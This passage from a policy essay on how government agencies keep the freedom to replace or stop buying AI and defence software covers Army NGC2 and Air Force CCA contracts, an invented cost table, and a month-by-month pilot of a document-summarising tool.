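A decision to stop means little if the agency can't carry it out. The contract should let the agency export its data and corrections in a documented format, share the outputs with whoever needs them, and get help from the supplier for some months after the contract ends. Someone should then test these rights, for example by having an engineer export a month of work and try to load it into another product. If half the tags are missing, it is much better to find out in month 1, when the supplier still wants to please the customer.

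The agency can also build its software so that it can replace the model. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, propose a design in which commercial models only analyse information, while the government owns the software that controls how people use the results. A document-summarising tool could follow it like this:

1. The agency's own software sends a document to a model and records which version it used.
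2. It converts the answer into a standard format, so that later steps don't depend on one company's style.
3. It applies the agency's rules, such as sending any summary that names a child to a senior analyst.
4. An analyst accepts or rejects the summary, and the software logs the decision.

To change models, engineers would rewrite only the connection in the first two steps. Wei and Shu also want governments to be able to stay on one version of a model or return to an earlier one, because a supplier's update can change what the model gets wrong or refuses to do. They want a planned "degraded" way of working for when no model is available. Their test for a military system is whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or lost its certification.

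The design is plausible, and the removal of Claude from Palantir's Maven platform suggests that changing a model is quicker when the software around it stays the same. But Wei and Shu support the design with an argument, not an experiment, and they withhold the details of their framework as trade secrets. The control software also has to belong to the government in practice. If a contractor builds it and only the contractor understands it, the agency will depend on the contractor instead of the model company. The design also does little about lost skills unless staff practise the degraded way of working.

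Agencies can rehearse working without the tool. For example, ten analysts could go without it for two days every three months. If the tool normally saves each of them an hour a day, each rehearsal takes 20 extra hours of work. The agency learns which tasks fall behind and whether staff still know the old method, so its next estimate of the exit cost will be much better than a guess. It could also use those days to run saved examples through a rival's model. Switching off a system without warning would be reckless in urgent military work, but units could practise without it during exercises.

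### Two suppliers for the Army's command software

An agency can also protect its choice by paying more than one supplier, as the Army did with NGC2. In July 2025 it signed an 11-month, $99.6 million prototype agreement with a team led by the defence company Anduril, according to the U.S. Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award* (2025). The team was to supply the 4th Infantry Division with all four layers, including one that organises data and one that runs applications. In September the Army signed a separate $26 million agreement with Lockheed Martin, lasting up to 16 months, for a data layer in the 25th Infantry Division. More than 80 companies had submitted proposals for that round, according to the U.S. Army's *Army announces additional competitive award for Next Generation Command and Control* (2025).

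On 22 June 2026 the Army chose Anduril to lead a common data layer for the whole service, working with Palantir and a smaller company, Raft. It based the choice on ten months of feedback and data from the two divisions, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). Soldiers had used both systems in large exercises, which provided much better evidence than written proposals would have, and the Army could have chosen Lockheed's.

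However, the Army could hardly tell how much of any difference in results came from the data layer, because one division was heavy and the other light, they had different network equipment, and the companies had different jobs. Army and industry officials described the two efforts as complementary rather than competitive, according to DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline* (2026). Anduril had also worked on earlier NGC2 experiments, and in March 2026 the Army had given it a ten-year agreement worth up to $20 billion, which made it easy for the Army to buy from Anduril once it had chosen the company.

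On 30 September the Army signed a five-year contract with Anduril worth up to $1.8 billion. The base period, worth $162.8 million, is for extending the data layer to I Corps, which focuses on the Pacific, according to DefenseScoop's *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (2026). The base period accounts for only 9% of the ceiling. If the rest consists of options, the Army will have a natural review point when the base period ends.

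By then the Army may have no working alternative. Lockheed is now helping to put Anduril's data layer into the 25th Infantry Division, a job that Anduril hoped to finish by the end of 2026. Companies still compete to build applications. The Army is paying nine of them $93.6 million over one year to do so (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*). One of the nine, Air, has announced a contract worth up to $200 million over five years (Edwards, 2026, *Air Books $200M DOW Contract for Army NGC2*). Anduril is probably right that a common data layer lets the Army add new systems without rebuilding everything underneath, and this should make each application easier to replace. But every application built on Anduril's layer is another one that companies might have to adapt if the Army replaced the layer.

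### Two aircraft and six software companies

The Air Force has kept more competition going in its Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, which is developing semi-autonomous drones to fly alongside crewed fighters. In April 2024 it chose General Atomics and Anduril, out of five bidders, to build prototypes. Before production it invited all five to bid again, and the same two won, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. They may have had the best aircraft, but they had also had two years of government money and flight tests that the other three lacked, and reopening a competition helps less when only some bidders have had that support.

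The Air Force buys the flying software separately. In June 2026 it put six companies into a six-year pool and paid three of them (Anduril, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI) for a first six-month phase. It will keep one or two of the three for another six months and choose a main supplier by summer 2027. The Air Force can buy licences from any of the six throughout, and will pay the full licence fee only for software that gives pilots a useful combat capability, according to the service's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*.

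This is a good example of paying in stages. A company that falls behind can lose its funding after six months, and the Air Force can go back to a rejected company later. The prospect of being replaced should also make the winner try harder, though the programme is too new to tell whether it does.

The Air Force owns the technical standard that connects the software to the aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* (2026) reports that by February 2026 Collins had begun testing its software in flight on General Atomics' drone, and Shield AI had begun testing its own on Anduril's. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's buying of fighters and advanced aircraft, said this proved that the service was not locked in to one supplier. The flights do show that an aircraft can fly with another company's software,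 but a harder test would be to swap the two programs between the aircraft and record how many weeks it took.

### Whether rivals protect the choice to buy nothing

In both programmes, competition between suppliers preserved the choice of whom to buy from, but there is little sign that it preserved the option not to buy. In May 2026, before the Army had picked a data layer or held its largest test, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told senators that he wanted NGC2 in every division within two or three years. Breaking Defense's *Army picks Anduril to lead Next Gen C2 common data layer baseline* (2026) quotes him as calling this "simply a spending pacing item", "because we know what we need to do".

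The Air Force, too, seems to have decided early to buy drones. It wants about 1,000 and had already requested close to $1 billion to start buying them in fiscal 2027 (Smith, *GA-ASI, Anduril Win Air Force CCA Production Contracts*, 2026). It awarded the production contracts four months ahead of schedule, and General Atomics said manufacturing was by then "well underway". Both companies' live-fire tests came after the award, Anduril's in July and General Atomics' later, and a validation event was planned for December (DefenseScoop, *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics*, 2026).

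The invented case shows why the option to buy nothing matters. A good system is worth $60 million to the agency, a bad one loses $40 million, and each system is equally likely to be good or bad. The table gives the agency's average gain if trials identify good systems perfectly, excluding the costs of running and closing the trials.

| | Must buy one | May buy nothing |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier | $10 million | $30 million |
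| Two suppliers, whose systems succeed or fail independently | $35 million | $45 million |
| Two suppliers, whose systems succeed or fail together | $10 million | $30 million |

A second supplier helps an agency a great deal if the two systems fail for different reasons, such as poor engineering at one company. If both fail for the same reason, for instance because the task is unsuitable for AI, the agency is protected only if it is still free to buy neither.

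To test whether it needs a new system at all, an agency has to compare the system with something other than another version of the same idea. The 25th Infantry Division already had an improved network called C2 Fix before Lockheed added its data layer. The Army could have given a similar division C2 Fix alone and compared all three. The Air Force could compare its drones with the missiles or crewed aircraft the same money would buy.

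The services may have had good reasons to decide early. Army leaders had complained for years that their equipment couldn't share data, and a battalion and its headquarters had tried NGC2 in March 2025 before whole divisions did. If officials have deliberately decided that they need a capability, they can properly use a trial to choose whose version to buy. But they should say so, because Congress and the public may otherwise think the trial could have led them to reject the capability.

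The Air Force can still reconsider how many drones to buy. Its production contracts cover the first three batches, and it plans to have bought just over 150 drones by the end of the decade. It is also considering new designs for a second round. Novelly (2026) reports in *Up to six designs could move ahead in Air Force's next robot-wingman* that up to six could move ahead and that the early concept work could end by May 2027. The Air Force could use results from the first drones to judge whether it needs anything like 1,000.

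### Formality, lost projects and cost

Reviews can easily become a formality. Sweden's transport projects each had to pass three government decisions, and ministers cancelled very few. An agency can check for this by counting how many pilots its reviews stop. Suppose half of its pilots are bad, and honest reviewers would catch half of those. They would stop a quarter of all pilots and have about a 0.3% chance of renewing 20 in a row. An agency whose last 20 reviews all ended in renewal has either unusually good pilots or reviewers who don't feel able to refuse.

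Reviewers will also stop some useful projects by mistake. If they stop 80% of bad systems and 10% of good ones, and exit costs $5 million, the average result in the invented case is still $20.75 million, compared with $10 million if the agency always continued. But this assumes that half of the systems are bad. If more than about 81% are good, the same reviewers lower the average result. An agency that chooses its pilots very carefully therefore needs a strict review less, provided it has evidence that its choices are that good.

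Driscoll told the senators that the biggest risk to the Army's modernisation was moving too slowly. Commanders whose radios and software can't exchange data in a war have reason to agree. But a well-timed review need not cause much delay. The Army chose its data layer about a month before the July test finished. The test showed that some hardware failed in desert heat, and soldiers had to cool it with T-shirts soaked in ice water, though the test was not a contest between the two data layers. Waiting for the results would have taken a few weeks, in a rollout planned to last years. The Army did wait for the results before signing the $1.8 billion contract.

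A full review of a small trial could cost more than the software. Most small trials need only an account limit and an expiry date, which take perhaps two hours to set up. If an agency ran 100 such trials and ten reached a limit, it could spend 40 hours reviewing each of those ten. Setup and reviews would together take 600 hours, about a third of one person's working year.

### The 50-analyst pilot, month by month

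The agency in the earlier example has 2,000 analysts and wants to try a document-summarising tool with 50 of them. Suppose its figures match those in the $40 million case, so it has to decide by month 8.

Before the pilot starts, the agency randomly chooses the 50 analysts who will use the tool and another 50 who will work without it. It will expand the pilot only if the first group finishes at least 10% more files than the second, after allowing for how fast each analyst worked before, with no increase in errors. The agency's finance director, who did not propose the pilot, will decide. The contract lasts 14 months, caps the number of accounts at 60 and keeps new features switched off until the agency accepts them.

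In month 1, an engineer exports the analysts' corrections and finds that the dates are missing. The supplier fixes this within a week. Two analysts also write correct summaries of 200 documents, and the agency will test rival models against these summaries.

In month 2, a supervisor reads 100 requests and finds four that involve complaints from the public. This is a new type of task, so the supervisor refers it to the finance director. She pauses this use of the tool because the complaints contain personal details and nobody has checked how the tool handles them.

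In month 3, ten analysts work without the tool for two days. They finish slightly fewer files, but they still know how to do the work. The agency estimates its exit cost at $7.5 million, close to what it expected, so it keeps the same review date.

In month 4, managers ask to cancel eight vacancies for human readers. The finance director refuses to cancel them before the review in month 8. If each reader costs $90,000 a year, filling the jobs for those four months costs $240,000, though the agency also gets the readers' work. If she agreed to cancel them, the agency might later need a year to hire and train readers, and the review would come too late.

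In month 5, the supplier offers a feature that ranks files by importance. It stays off because analysts would probably start reading the top files first, which the trial was not meant to test.

In month 6, the main results come in. Analysts with the tool finished 4% more files than the others, and 45 of the 50 say they like it. Ten analysts work another two days without it, and the engineer runs a rival's model on the 200 saved documents. The rival makes about as many errors, so changing supplier is unlikely to solve the problem.

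In month 7, a statistician from another office checks the figures. The sponsor argues that the tool raised output by 15% among the 12 analysts who handle long technical reports, and asks to keep it for everyone.

In month 8, the finance director lets the general permission expire, because 4% is well short of the 10% target. The result for technical reports is promising, but the sponsor picked that group after seeing the figures, and a group of 12 could do well by chance. She approves a new six-month trial with 30 analysts who work on such reports, again with a target of 10%. The other analysts stop using the tool over the next few weeks. The new trial ends in month 14, on the same day as the contract.
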